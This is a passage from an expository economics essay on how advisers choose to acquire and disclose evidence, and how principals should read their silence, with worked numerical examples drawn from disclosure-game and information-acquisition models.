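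The ban works only if the adviser expects the principal to enforce it. Once the adviser reports that the state is in the middle, both sides want the middle action. If the adviser expects the principal to allow it then, research is again worth only 3. Szalay therefore limits the argument to settings where the principal can't easily change the rule, such as courts, where a judge who finds the evidence inconclusive must still convict or acquit. In the fuller version of the model, banning intermediate actions can benefit the principal when the adviser cares moderately about the decision. An adviser that cares very little responds too weakly to justify the loss of good options, and one that cares a great deal will do the research anyway.

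A principal can also restrict what the adviser may say. In a 2010 paper that Argenziano and colleagues summarise, Péter Eső and Szalay study an unbiased adviser that can learn the exact state for a fixed fee. They find that limiting its messages in advance can make the adviser willing to pay a higher fee.

The earlier example with a uniform state and quadratic losses shows how this could work. If the adviser may say anything, learning the state reduces its average loss from 0.083 to zero, so it will pay a fee of up to 0.083 to learn. Suppose instead that it has to tick "low" or "high" on a form, and the principal then chooses 0.25 or 0.75. An informed adviser loses 0.021 on average, while an uninformed one loses 0.146. The adviser will now pay up to 0.125, more than before, because the form has no box for "don't know". Stock analysts also choose from a fixed set of ratings, although "hold"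 gives an analyst who has done little work a safe option.

### Paying to be believed

Claims of diligence are unconvincing partly because they cost nothing. *Signaling Covertly Acquired Information* (Ekmekci and Kos, 2020) studies an adviser that can back up its message with an expensive action. The adviser first decides in secret whether to pay to learn if the state is good or bad. It then chooses how much to spend on a wasteful action that the principal can see and that costs less in the good state. The paper's examples include a corporate raider making a takeover offer and a central bank defending its currency.

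Suppose the bad state is worth 1, the good state is worth 2, and the two are equally likely. The adviser's payoff is the value the principal expects, minus the adviser's own costs. These invented numbers fit the version of the model in which the cost of an action rises with the square of its size, and any given action costs half as much in the good state as in the bad one.

If the principal knew that the adviser was informed, an action that cost 1 in the bad state would be a convincing sign of good news, because an adviser with bad news would gain nothing by paying 1 to raise the principal's estimate from 1 to 2. But if learning is secret and costs 0.05, the adviser could skip the research and take the action every time. This bluff would save 0.05 for certain, and the bad state occurs only half the time, so the action has to cost an additional 0.1 in that state, or 1.1 in total, to deter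 it. More expensive research requires a more wasteful action. In this equilibrium, the principal can infer from the action or its absence that the adviser investigated, and whether the news was good or bad.

In other equilibria, the adviser learns nothing. To choose between equilibria, Ekmekci and Kos repeatedly delete strategies that could never be a best response for the adviser in any equilibrium with the same outcome, and they reject outcomes that can no longer occur in equilibrium after the deletions. With the cost function in this example, only the outcome with research survives when the cost of learning is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Above that threshold, only the outcome without research survives, so the principal no longer believes that the adviser did any research.

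The adviser would be better off if the principal could see whether it had investigated. When its research is hidden and costs 0.05, its average payoff is 1.175. If the principal could see that it had not investigated, she would expect a value of 1.5, and the adviser would receive all of it without incurring the research cost. In the working paper, an adviser whose research is visible therefore never investigates if research has a cost. The journal version, Ekmekci and Kos (2023), concludes more cautiously that the adviser does not necessarily investigate when learning is observable, but always does when learning is covert and the cost of information is low.

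With some other cost functions, when research costs are in an intermediate range, the adviser learns nothing but takes a costly action anyway. It does this to show that it is uninformed, so that the principal does not mistake it for an adviser with bad news. The principal would therefore need to know what the action costs the adviser in each state before treating it as evidence of research.

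## What does silence mean when a search can fail by chance?

Suppose the banker's research can now produce hard evidence, such as audited accounts that settle what the target firm is worth. The banker's effort is fixed, and the chief executive knows how likely the research is to produce evidence. In the example near the start, a search could only turn up good news, so a silent adviser had nothing to show. Here the research can also turn up bad news, so a silent banker may have found nothing or may be hiding what it found.

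### When the principal knows that evidence exists

If the chief executive is sure that the banker has the accounts, she should take silence to mean the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with an example about boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

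Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, applies the same unravelling argument to students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 disclose their grades. An employer then expects an average of 2.9 from the rest, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the expected average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have reason to disclose too. The process continues down to 2.0, because the best members of any silent group are above its average and gain by disclosing.

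Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without a chain of steps. A salesman with several pieces of data about a product can always reveal them all and get the quality estimate they justify, so whatever he chooses to report must get him an estimate at least that high. But in equilibrium the buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, every estimate must equal the one the full data would justify.

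The proof requires the buyer to notice when something is missing, as if, Milgrom points out, the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The salesman must also want the buyer to think well of the product whatever the data show. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who earns more from some products than from others and may lose money on a sale. If the buyer does not know which kind of product is on offer, a silent seller may be hiding bad news about a profitable product or good news about an unprofitable one, and unravelling can stop. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the adviser can prove anything true and always prefers higher decisions, and the principal has diminishing marginal utility.

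### When the adviser may have nothing to show

Milgrom suggested letting the number of findings vary at random, unverifiable by the buyer, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager has no information with some probability and cannot prove having none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

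Unravelling stops because a manager with bad news can benefit from staying silent. Some silent managers have learned nothing, and their firms are average as a group, so their presence raises investors' estimate of every silent firm.

The model has a simple solution in the uniform case, where the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The numbers below are a new calculation from the model, not quoted from either paper. With probability p the adviser gets evidence that shows the state exactly, and otherwise it gets nothing. Whether it gets evidence does not depend on the state. The adviser wants the principal's estimate of the state to be as high as possible.

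Let s be the principal's estimate after silence. The adviser discloses any finding above s and withholds any below it. Silence therefore has two sources. With probability 1 − p the adviser has nothing, and the state is then 1/2 on average. With probability ps it has a finding below s, and the state is then s/2 on average. The principal's estimate must equal the weighted average of the two:

s = [(1 − p)/2 + ps²/2] / [(1 − p) + ps]

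Multiplying out gives

ps² + 2(1 − p)s − (1 − p) = 0

If r stands for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

s = r / (1 + r)

The adviser stays silent with probability (1 − p) + ps = r and has no finding with probability r². So a fraction r²/r = r of silences are honest, and in the remaining 1 − r the adviser is hiding a finding.

| Chance that the adviser gets evidence (p) | Chance that it stays silent | Principal's estimate after silence | Chance that silence hides a finding |
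|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, if silence ever occurred |

Suppose the target firm is worth between $60 million and $100 million, and the banker's research produces evidence three times out of four. Before hearing from the banker, the chief executive values the firm at $80 million. If the banker stays silent, she should lower this to about $73 million, and there is an even chance that the banker is hiding evidence.

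A small chance of failure produces a lot of silence. When research fails 1% of the time, r is 0.1, so the adviser stays silent 10% of the time and is hiding a finding in nine out of ten of those cases. The harm is limited because the adviser withholds only findings in the bottom 9% of the range. The principal therefore has a good idea of the state in these cases, even though she never sees the evidence.

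The principal can also set a lower limit on her estimate without knowing exactly how the adviser decides what to withhold. Smith notes, citing a 2011 paper by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, that the equilibrium rule makes the expected state after silence as low as any disclosure rule could make it. With p at 0.75, the average state after silence would be 0.339 if the adviser withheld only findings below 1/4, and 0.35 if it withheld everything below 1/2. Both are above the equilibrium value of 1/3. So if the principal knows p and knows that failures are unrelated to the state, she has no reason to go below 1/3. But she would need a lower estimate if research tended to fail when the firm was worthless, because the failure would then be bad news too.

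Smith shows that if the state follows a normal distribution, the chance of disclosure does not depend on its mean or variance. A firm that everyone already knows to be profitable has a higher average, but it also faces a higher standard for good news. Raising the variance has two effects that cancel out. It puts more of the possible findings below any given cut-off under the mean, but it also makes the hidden findings worse, which lowers the estimate after silence and therefore the cut-off.

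### Why an adviser prefers to look poorly informed

In the table, the estimate after silence is lower when evidence is more likely, so an adviser with nothing to show and one with something to hide would both like the principal to think that their research often fails. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a much more general version of this result. It covers, for example, a prosecutor who may have DNA evidence, witness testimony, both or neither, and can present any part of it.

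Expecting "more evidence" is hard to define when evidence comes in several kinds. Rappoport's definition compares pairs of advisers in which one could pass for the other by leaving something out. A principal expects more evidence under one belief than under another if, in every such pair, the first belief makes the adviser with more evidence relatively more likely. In the equilibrium that is best for the principal, expecting more evidence leads her to a decision that is the same or worse for the adviser after every message. Conversely, if the first belief is worse for the adviser than the second whatever the principal's preferences, she must expect more evidence under the first.

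Rappoport connects this with the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic investigators. He cites a 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, which found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Jurors who expect a laboratory report and don't get one may suspect that the prosecutor left it out. A prosecutor choosing among jurors would therefore prefer those who expect little from forensic science.

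An adviser may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. If disclosing a finding costs the adviser c, in fees or in secrets given away to competitors, then even an adviser known to have evidence will withhold some of it. In the uniform case, it withholds every finding below 2c, as long as c is less than 1/2, and the principal's estimate after silence is c. A cost of 1/6 therefore leads to the same estimate as a 4% chance of failure. But with the cost, every silent adviser has a finding to produce if the principal demands the documents, while with chance failure, one silent adviser in five has none.

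Smith suggests using what outsiders know about the manager to choose between these explanations. When a company blacks out parts of a contract in a public filing, it has the contract, so a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason. A drug company's trial results arrive at times that investors cannot predict, which fits Dye's model better. Neither model fits earnings forecasts well, because managers usually know something about their firm's earnings and often disclose bad news. Smith cites estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers disclose bad news. Managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour, whereas in the models they care only about today's share price.

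### Do people read silence correctly?

Laboratory experiments usually start with the easier case, in which the receiver knows that the sender has information. In the simple game studied in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. In theory, the information should have unravelled, but senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld.

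The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. Senders seem to have hidden bad news because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too generously, not because they failed to think the game through. Receivers' actions were also strongly related to their own stated beliefs, so their generosity was probably not just carelessness.

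Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, vary how much evidence there is and how much of it a sender can show. The sender sees the state and noisy signals about it, and can disclose one signal in some treatments and up to three in others. The number of signals available is 10, 50 or equal to this limit. Receivers know both the limit and the number available. They earn more the closer their guess is to the state, while the sender always wants a higher guess.

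When the sender can show every signal it has, it can mislead the receiver only by leaving some out, and senders often leave out unfavourable ones. For the same disclosed signals and the same number available, receivers guess lower when the sender could have disclosed more, but not low enough. Their mistakes about concealed evidence are larger than their mistakes about evidence that nobody has selected, and about as large as when the sender picks the best signals from a larger pool. A model in which receivers are somewhat naive accounts for all these errors.

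The experiment also shows a reason for silence that Dye's model leaves out. Farina and colleagues call a minority of senders "deception averse". These senders disclose their best signals when the state is high, but when it is low, they hold back favourable signals that would be misleading. Their silence is informative because they are being honest. In simulations, forcing senders to disclose as many signals as they can has mixed effects, partly because it removes this information.

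These participants at least knew that the sender had evidence. A principal facing Dye's adviser has a harder task, because a silent adviser may have found nothing or may be hiding bad news. She should therefore give the adviser some benefit of the doubt. With p at 0.75, she should lower her estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, rather than leave it unchanged or assume the worst.

### Films that critics cannot see

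Film studios usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes they withhold them, which is called a cold opening. Filmgoers know that the studio has the film and could have shown it, so by the unravelling argument only the very worst films should open cold. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the US box office. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films. One would expect both results if some filmgoers failed to infer that an unreviewed film was probably bad.

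A companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), describes the full set of 1,414 films released between 2000 and 2009, of which 163 opened cold, before critics could review them. Critics later rated the cold-opened films about 32 percentile points lower on average than the others, near the 21st percentile. The revenue comparison controls for ratings, budget, advertising, the number of cinemas and other features, so cold-opened films should have earned no premium if filmgoers had correctly inferred their quality.

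The revenue figures are weaker evidence than the experiments because studios choose which films to open cold. They may choose films that would lose most from reviews, or that sell well for reasons the data do not capture. As the 2013 paper points out, an acclaimed film would probably not earn more by opening cold. The premium also comes mainly from 2006–2009. For 2000–2005, when few films opened cold, it is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, the fans' disappointment is harder to explain by selection alone, because viewers who expected a bad film would have had less reason to be disappointed.

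To explain the pattern, Brown and colleagues use a model in which people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. The least strategic filmgoers think that studios open films cold at random, so they assume that an unreviewed film is average. A studio that expects all filmgoers to think this way opens every below-average film cold. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, those films have an average quality of 25. A filmgoer who followed Grossman's argument and assumed a quality of 0 would also be wrong, because the right inference from silence depends on how credulous the studio thinks its audience is. Studios actually opened only about 12% of films cold, far fewer than the half predicted in this example.

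### What credulity and feedback change

In the uniform example, a credulous principal gives the adviser a reason to hide more. If p is 0.75 and she keeps her estimate at 1/2 after silence, the adviser withholds every finding below 1/2 and stays silent 62.5% of the time, up from 50% when she reads silence correctly. The true average after silence is 0.35. Her average squared error rises from 0.037 to 0.052, and her average estimate, which is the adviser's average payoff, rises from 0.5 to 0.59. When she reads silence correctly, her estimates are right on average, so hiding evidence does not raise the adviser's average payoff.

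Evidence is also less valuable to the adviser when the principal is credulous. It raises the adviser's average payoff by only 0.125, compared with 0.22 when she is suitably sceptical, because an adviser without evidence already does well with a credulous principal. Credulity therefore gives the adviser more reason to hide findings and, if it can choose how hard to search, less reason to look for them.

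Feedback might teach her to be more sceptical. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting, but they limit that finding to play without repeated feedback. Filmgoers get some feedback from seeing the film, but each sees few cold openings and may not connect a bad evening with the missing reviews. Studios, by contrast, see the revenue from every release. Cold openings rose from about 6% of the total in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning to exploit their audience's limited reasoning.

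When searches can fail by chance, the principal learns little from a single disappointing outcome. If the chief executive buys after hearing nothing and the firm proves to be worth $62 million, she still doesn't know whether the banker had seen the accounts. A long record is more useful. She can use the average value of the firms on which the banker was silent to interpret its next silence, even if she never learns what it hid. In the uniform case, she can also estimate the share of its silences that hide a finding from its disclosure rate alone, because the two are equal. If a banker discloses evidence on 80% of its deals, about 80% of its silences hide a finding.

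## What does silence mean when effort is chosen in secret?

The chief executive in the last example knew how likely the banker's research was to produce evidence. If the banker secretly chooses how hard to search, she has to infer that likelihood from what evidence is worth to the banker. Evidence is worth more to the banker when she reacts badly to silence, and she does so when she expects the banker to have searched hard. She therefore has to work out the banker's effort and the meaning of its silence together.

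### An adviser with a different opinion

The adviser in Che and Kartik's basic model differs from the principal only in its prior opinion about the state. It chooses the probability p that its research produces a signal, which is the true state plus random noise. A higher p takes more effort. The signal is hard evidence, but the adviser cannot prove that its research failed.

This example applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. The chief executive thinks the target firm is worth $80 million and the banker thinks it is worth $90 million, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. Both want the chief executive's bid to match the firm's true value, and both lose the square of any gap. The banker may obtain an independent valuation, whose error also has a standard deviation of $10 million. Since the valuation is as precise as their opinions, each moves halfway towards it. If it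 is $100 million, her estimate rises to $90 million and the banker's to $95 million. Whatever the valuation, the banker then wants a bid $5 million higher than she does.

Suppose she bids $78.5 million if she hears nothing. If she saw a valuation of $70 million, she would lower her bid to $75 million. The banker would think $80 million was the right bid, and $78.5 million is closer to that, so it stays silent. A valuation of $50 million would lower the banker's own estimate of the firm's worth to $70 million. The banker would then rather she bid $65 million than $78.5 million, so it would disclose the valuation. It withholds only valuations between about $57 million and $77 million, whereas the adviser in the Dye model withholds everything below a cut-off.

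Her best response to silence is to bid $78.5 million if she expects the research to succeed half the time. If she expects it to succeed 90% of the time, she bids only $74.1 million, because the banker is more likely to be hiding a disappointing valuation. In that case, the banker withholds valuations between about $48 million and $68 million. Che and Kartik prove that each level of expected effort leads to exactly one such outcome. They also prove that the decision after silence moves further from the adviser's opinion as the disagreement or the expected effort grows. They call this the "prejudicial effect", although the principal is drawing the correct inference. It also hurts an honest banker who found nothing.

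### Why disagreement makes an adviser work harder

A banker whose opinion matched hers would search only to make the bid more accurate. The valuation cuts the variance of the estimate from 100 to 50, in squared millions of dollars, so it is worth 50 to such a banker.

The optimistic banker has two further reasons to search. The first is what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. The banker expects a bid of $80 million to be $10 million too low on average without a valuation, but only $5 million too low with one. Narrowing the gap is worth 10² − 5² = 75. The chief executive, however, expects the valuation to move the banker closer to her view. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this pattern is general. Roughly, when two people start with different priors, each expects better information to move the other towards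 their own prior on average.

The banker also wants to avoid what the bidder infers from silence. If the banker discloses nothing, she bids $78.5 million instead of $80 million, which leaves a gap of $11.5 million by the banker's estimate. Avoiding that lower bid is worth another 32 to the banker. If she expected the research to succeed 90% of the time, avoiding it would be worth about 153, more than the other two gains combined.

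The table shows these gains when she expects the research to succeed half the time. The last column is for a banker who shares her opinion but wants a bid $5 million above the true value.

| What a valuation is worth to the banker | Same opinion, same aim | Thinks the firm is worth $10 million more | Wants a bid $5 million too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate bid | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Moving her towards its opinion | 0 | 75 | 0 |
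| Escaping her reading of silence | 0 | 32 | 17 |

Che and Kartik prove that an adviser makes more effort the more its opinion differs from the principal's. But a larger difference also leads the adviser to withhold a wider range of findings. If the chance of success were fixed, the principal would do best with an adviser that shared her opinion, because it would hide nothing.

In the example, an optimistic banker whose research succeeds half the time is as useful to her as a like-minded banker whose research succeeds about 39% of the time. But if the cost of effort rises with the square of p, the probability of success, and the optimistic banker chooses p = 0.5, a like-minded banker with the same costs chooses only about 0.16, well below the 0.39 needed to be as useful. She is clearly better off with the optimist.

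More generally, Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is always better for the principal than none. When the disagreement is small, halving it cuts the gain from persuasion to a quarter. The harm from withholding falls to about an eighth, because the adviser withholds a narrower range of findings and silence misleads the principal less about each of them. With a slight disagreement, the principal therefore gains more from the adviser's extra effort than she loses from withheld findings.

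A very large disagreement can give the adviser less reason to look for evidence if the principal tends to dismiss findings that contradict her views, or to take them as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. The adviser would then expect her to ignore what it found. Che and Kartik offer a little evidence for the persuasion motive. In a simple regression, they find that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. But difficult cases might produce both longer opinions and more dissent, even if judges had no wish to persuade anyone.

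### Opinions and preferences

If the chief executive expected the same effort from the banker in the last column of the table as from the optimist, both would withhold the same valuations and their silence would mean the same thing. But this banker has no persuasion motive, because it doesn't expect a valuation to raise her bid on average. It therefore searches less than the optimist at the same research costs, so she should expect less effort from it and treat its silence as milder news.

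This makes a small bias in preferences less useful to the principal than a small difference of opinion. A biased adviser makes extra effort only to avoid the inference she draws from silence, and when the bias is near zero, the gain from that effort is of the same order as the harm from withholding. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, she does worse at first as the bias grows from zero, then better. She prefers the biased adviser to an unbiased one only once the bias reaches about twice the standard deviation of her prior.

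An opinion and a bias can also reinforce each other. A banker that wants a high bid will search harder if it expects the evidence to support one than if it doubts that the evidence will help. If the opinion and the bias pull in opposite directions, they can cancel out at the disclosure stage. Suppose the optimistic banker also wants a bid $5 million below the true value. After any valuation it wants the same bid as she does, so it hides nothing. It still gains 75 from a valuation, compared with 50 for a like-minded banker, because without one she would bid $80 million and it would want $85 million.

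The chief executive would lose much of this effort if she let the optimistic banker set the bid. Without any research, the banker would bid $90 million, which it considers right on average, and a valuation would be worth only 50 to it. Che and Kartik show that when the principal and adviser start with different opinions, giving the adviser authority makes it complacent, and the principal does better to keep the decision. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that authority makes an agent search harder, but in their model both sides would choose to do nothing if they had no information, so authority makes no difference when the search fails.

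### How suspicion and effort reinforce each other

Che and Kartik can't rule out several equilibrium levels of effort for the same adviser, and they focus on the highest. A new calculation for a simpler case shows how several levels can arise. It uses the last section's uniform example, in which the adviser wants the principal's estimate to be as high as possible, and lets the adviser choose p, the probability of obtaining evidence, at a cost of kp²/2.

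Let s be her estimate after silence. Evidence helps the adviser only if it shows a state above s, so on average it is worth (1 − s)²/2. In the last section, s was r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − p and p is now the effort she expects. The value of evidence is therefore

1 / (2(1 + r)²)

The adviser raises its effort until the marginal cost, kp, equals this value, or until p reaches 1. Her expectation also has to be correct. Replacing p with 1 − r² gives the condition for an equilibrium with effort below 1:

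2k(1 − r)(1 + r)³ = 1

At k = 0.35 this equation has two solutions, and full effort is a third equilibrium.

| Effort p | Principal's estimate after silence | Chance that silence hides a finding | Adviser's average payoff after costs | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.459 | 0.058 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.343 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, if silence ever occurred | 0.325 | 0 |

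If the principal expects an effort of 0.48, silence lowers her estimate only from 0.5 to 0.42. Evidence is then worth 0.169 to the adviser, which is just enough to justify that effort. If she expects full effort, she treats silence as the worst possible news, and evidence is worth 0.5 to the adviser. That exceeds the marginal cost of 0.35, so the adviser searches as hard as it can, and her expectation proves correct.

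The equilibrium at 0.95 is unstable. If she expected 0.93, the adviser would choose 0.89, and if she kept revising her expectation to match its choice, both would gradually fall to 0.48. If she expected 0.97, the adviser would choose 1. The other two equilibria are stable under small errors in her expectation.

She could therefore know the adviser's costs and motives exactly and still not know how to interpret its silence. Its record would help her, because the adviser discloses evidence 28% of the time in the low-effort equilibrium, 77% of the time in the fragile one and always under full effort.

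The cost of effort determines which equilibria exist. The product (1 − r)(1 + r)³ is at most 27/16, reached when r is 1/2, so if k is below 8/27, or about 0.30, there is no equilibrium with partial effort and only full effort remains. The adviser then always has evidence and always discloses it, and the principal would take silence to mean that the adviser was hiding the worst possible finding. If k is above 1/2, full effort is not worthwhile even when silence lowers the principal's estimate to zero, so only a low-effort equilibrium remains, with p below 0.30.

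Small changes in the cost of research can therefore have large effects. Suppose k is just above 8/27 and the two sides are in the equilibrium with the lowest effort. The adviser finds evidence about three times out of four and stays silent half the time. If k falls just below 8/27, that equilibrium disappears, effort jumps to 1 and the adviser is no longer silent.

Wong and Yang (2018), in *Dynamic Expert Incentives*, find the same self-fulfilling pattern in a model where an adviser searches over time and reveals only good news. For an intermediate range of costs, the adviser searches at full effort until it finds something in one equilibrium and never searches in another. Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, study this phenomenon in a wide class of games, including disclosure games, and use "expectation conformity" for cases in which learning more becomes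 more worthwhile when the other side expects it. In Xu and Suen's (2012) *Investment in Concealable Information*, where evidence can only be good or bad, the benefit of searching also rises with how much searching the principal expects, but too slowly to create a second equilibrium.

In the uniform example, the adviser does best in the low-effort equilibrium and the principal does best under full effort. Her estimate is 0.5 on average in all three, so the adviser's losses come entirely from the cost of searching. Pavan and Tirole show that an informed party can fall into an "expectation trap" even when information is free. A seller of an asset may get a lower price just because buyers expect it to know more. Such a seller would rather convince buyers that it was too busy to investigate than prove that it investigated thoroughly.

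### Why watching the search can stop it

Suppose the principal in the uniform example insists on seeing how hard the adviser searches. She then interprets silence according to the adviser's actual effort, so her estimate averages 0.5 whatever that effort is. Searching is costly and doesn't benefit the adviser, so its effort falls to zero whenever k is above zero. Her average loss rises to 1/12, or 0.083, the same as with no adviser.

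The adviser keeps searching when effort is secret, because secretly searching less would not make the principal any less suspicious of silence. The principal benefits from this, even though after a silence she would like to know whether the adviser had searched.

Effort's fall to zero depends on the adviser caring only about persuading the chief executive and on its payoff rising linearly with her estimate. Che and Kartik's advisers also care about the quality of the decision. If the chief executive could see every valuation the optimistic banker obtained, the banker would no longer have to worry about how she interprets silence, but a valuation would still be worth 125 to it, so it would reduce its effort without stopping. The result also depends on which equilibrium is played. In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, a principal who sees the effort can get more of it by threatening to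 ignore an adviser that does too little.

Forcing an adviser to disclose everything can have the same effect as watching its effort. Xu and Suen point out that an adviser that only wants the principal's belief to be high has no reason to spend effort on evidence it must always reveal, since good and bad findings cancel out on average. They then study a milder rule that lets the adviser hide bad evidence but penalizes it each time it does. The following figures, calculated from their formulas, are for evidence that is right 90% of the time and an effort cost of p²/8.

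| Penalty for hiding bad evidence | Chance that the adviser obtains evidence | Chance that it hides bad evidence it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With this kind of cost function, a larger penalty leads to less research and more hiding, both of which hurt the principal. The penalty makes evidence less valuable to the adviser, so the adviser searches less. The principal knows this and becomes less suspicious of silence, which makes hiding more attractive. If effort barely responded to incentives, a larger penalty would reduce hiding. A regulator would therefore need to know how easily the adviser could cut back its research.

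Exposing an adviser's motives can also weaken its incentive to learn. In Onuchic's model, a seller whose margins are hidden can use selective disclosure to steer buyers towards profitable products, and it needs information to do so. This steering no longer works once buyers can see the margins, so the seller acquires less precise information. Buyers may end up better or worse off, because a seller that cannot commit to a disclosure rule also reveals more of what it knows when its margins are visible.

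### Does a second adviser help?

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that when advisers search separately, each has less reason to search if others are also searching, whether they share a bias or have opposite ones. A principal who distrusts one adviser and hires another may therefore weaken the first adviser's reason to search, although the second could reveal what the first hid if both held the same information.

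An invented example shows why. A firm is either good or bad, and if a banker that favours the deal stays silent, the chief executive believes there is a 0.2 chance that the firm is good. If the banker finds and discloses proof that it is good, her belief rises to 1, a gain of 0.8. Suppose a second banker also favours the deal and has a 50% chance of finding such proof when the firm is good. If the first banker now withholds its proof, her belief still rises to 1 half the time, and otherwise falls to 0.11 because both bankers are silent. Her belief would then average 0.56, so disclosing the first banker's proof raises it by only 0.44 on average.

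Suppose instead that the other banker opposes the deal and has a 50% chance of finding proof that the firm is bad when it is. Since the firm is good, this banker finds nothing, and the silence raises her belief that the firm is good from 0.2 to 0.33. The first banker's proof then adds 0.67, which is still less than the 0.8 it would add without that silence.

In both cases, an adviser with favourable evidence knows that silence would leave the principal too pessimistic. Other sources of information tend to correct this, so the adviser loses less if it fails to find the evidence. Once it discloses, it expects the others' reports to leave her belief unchanged on average. The argument depends on each adviser's payoff rising or falling linearly with her belief.

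She may therefore prefer one hard-working adviser to two who each do less. In a numerical example, Xu and Suen find that two opposed advisers serve her better when research is very easy or very hard, but one is better in between. They also prove that one is better if research is easy enough and evidence is accurate enough. A single adviser then always finds evidence and reveals it, so another signal would add little. Two advisers would each search less and sometimes hide what they found.

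Wong and Yang find an exception when advisers with the same bias search over time and have different costs. A low-cost adviser can motivate a high-cost one who would not have searched alone. As the low-cost adviser's silence continues, the principal becomes more pessimistic, and finding good news becomes worth more to the high-cost adviser. Advisers with equal costs still rely on each other's work and search less.

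An adviser's disclosure can also depend on the presence of other advisers. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that under certain assumptions, other advisers make an adviser disclose more when hiding evidence is costly and less when disclosing it is costly. If disclosure is costly, adding advisers can leave the principal worse off, even when the advisers' interests are opposed.

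## Is free learning different from cheap learning?

The banker in the last section chose how hard to search, but the research could produce only a full valuation or nothing. Advisers can often choose the question too. A banker might commission a valuation to the nearest million dollars, or only a check that the firm is worth more than some minimum. If detail is free, the banker has no reason to avoid it. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if detail costs anything, the adviser chooses research with at most one possible result it will prove and one it will keep quiet about. The principal can lose most of what she would have learned, even when the cost is close to zero.

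### Evidence at no cost

In their model, the adviser privately chooses any test of the state and sees the result. It can then pay a third party for a certificate that shows the principal both the test and its result. Without a certificate, she sees nothing. The adviser's payoff is the principal's estimate of the state, minus whatever the adviser has spent.

The figures below are a new calculation for a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with a certification cost of 0.1. For example, suppose an owner is selling a firm worth between $60 million and $100 million. The owner receives whatever the chief executive thinks the firm is worth and pays $4 million to have its accounts certified.

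As with the disclosure costs discussed earlier, the adviser certifies values above twice the fee, or 0.2, and stays silent about anything lower. The principal's estimate after silence is therefore 0.1. The owner stays silent when the firm is worth less than $68 million, and the chief executive then pays $64 million.

The adviser needs to know whether the state is above 0.2, but it gains nothing from knowing more. If the state is below 0.2, it gets 0.1 whatever it has learned. If the state is above 0.2 and the adviser learns only that, it can certify an estimate of 0.6. A finer test might let it certify 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half, which also averages 0.6. So when learning is free, the adviser may learn any amount of extra detail in equilibrium.

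| What the adviser learns about states above 0.2 | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.0007 |
| Whether the state is above 0.6 | 0.011 |
| Nothing more | 0.043 |

The adviser's average payoff is 0.42 in all three cases, because it pays for a certificate 80% of the time. The principal's average loss would be 0.083 if the adviser learned nothing, so the least informative of these equilibria gives her only about half of the benefit she could have had.

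### What the smallest cost changes

Now suppose a more detailed test costs even slightly more than a coarser one. An adviser that plans to certify two different findings, such as 0.4 and 0.8, could secretly buy a coarser test that merges them and certify their average instead. Because its payoff rises one for one with the principal's estimate, it would earn the same on average from its certificates and spend less on research. Planning to certify two different findings is therefore never optimal for the adviser.

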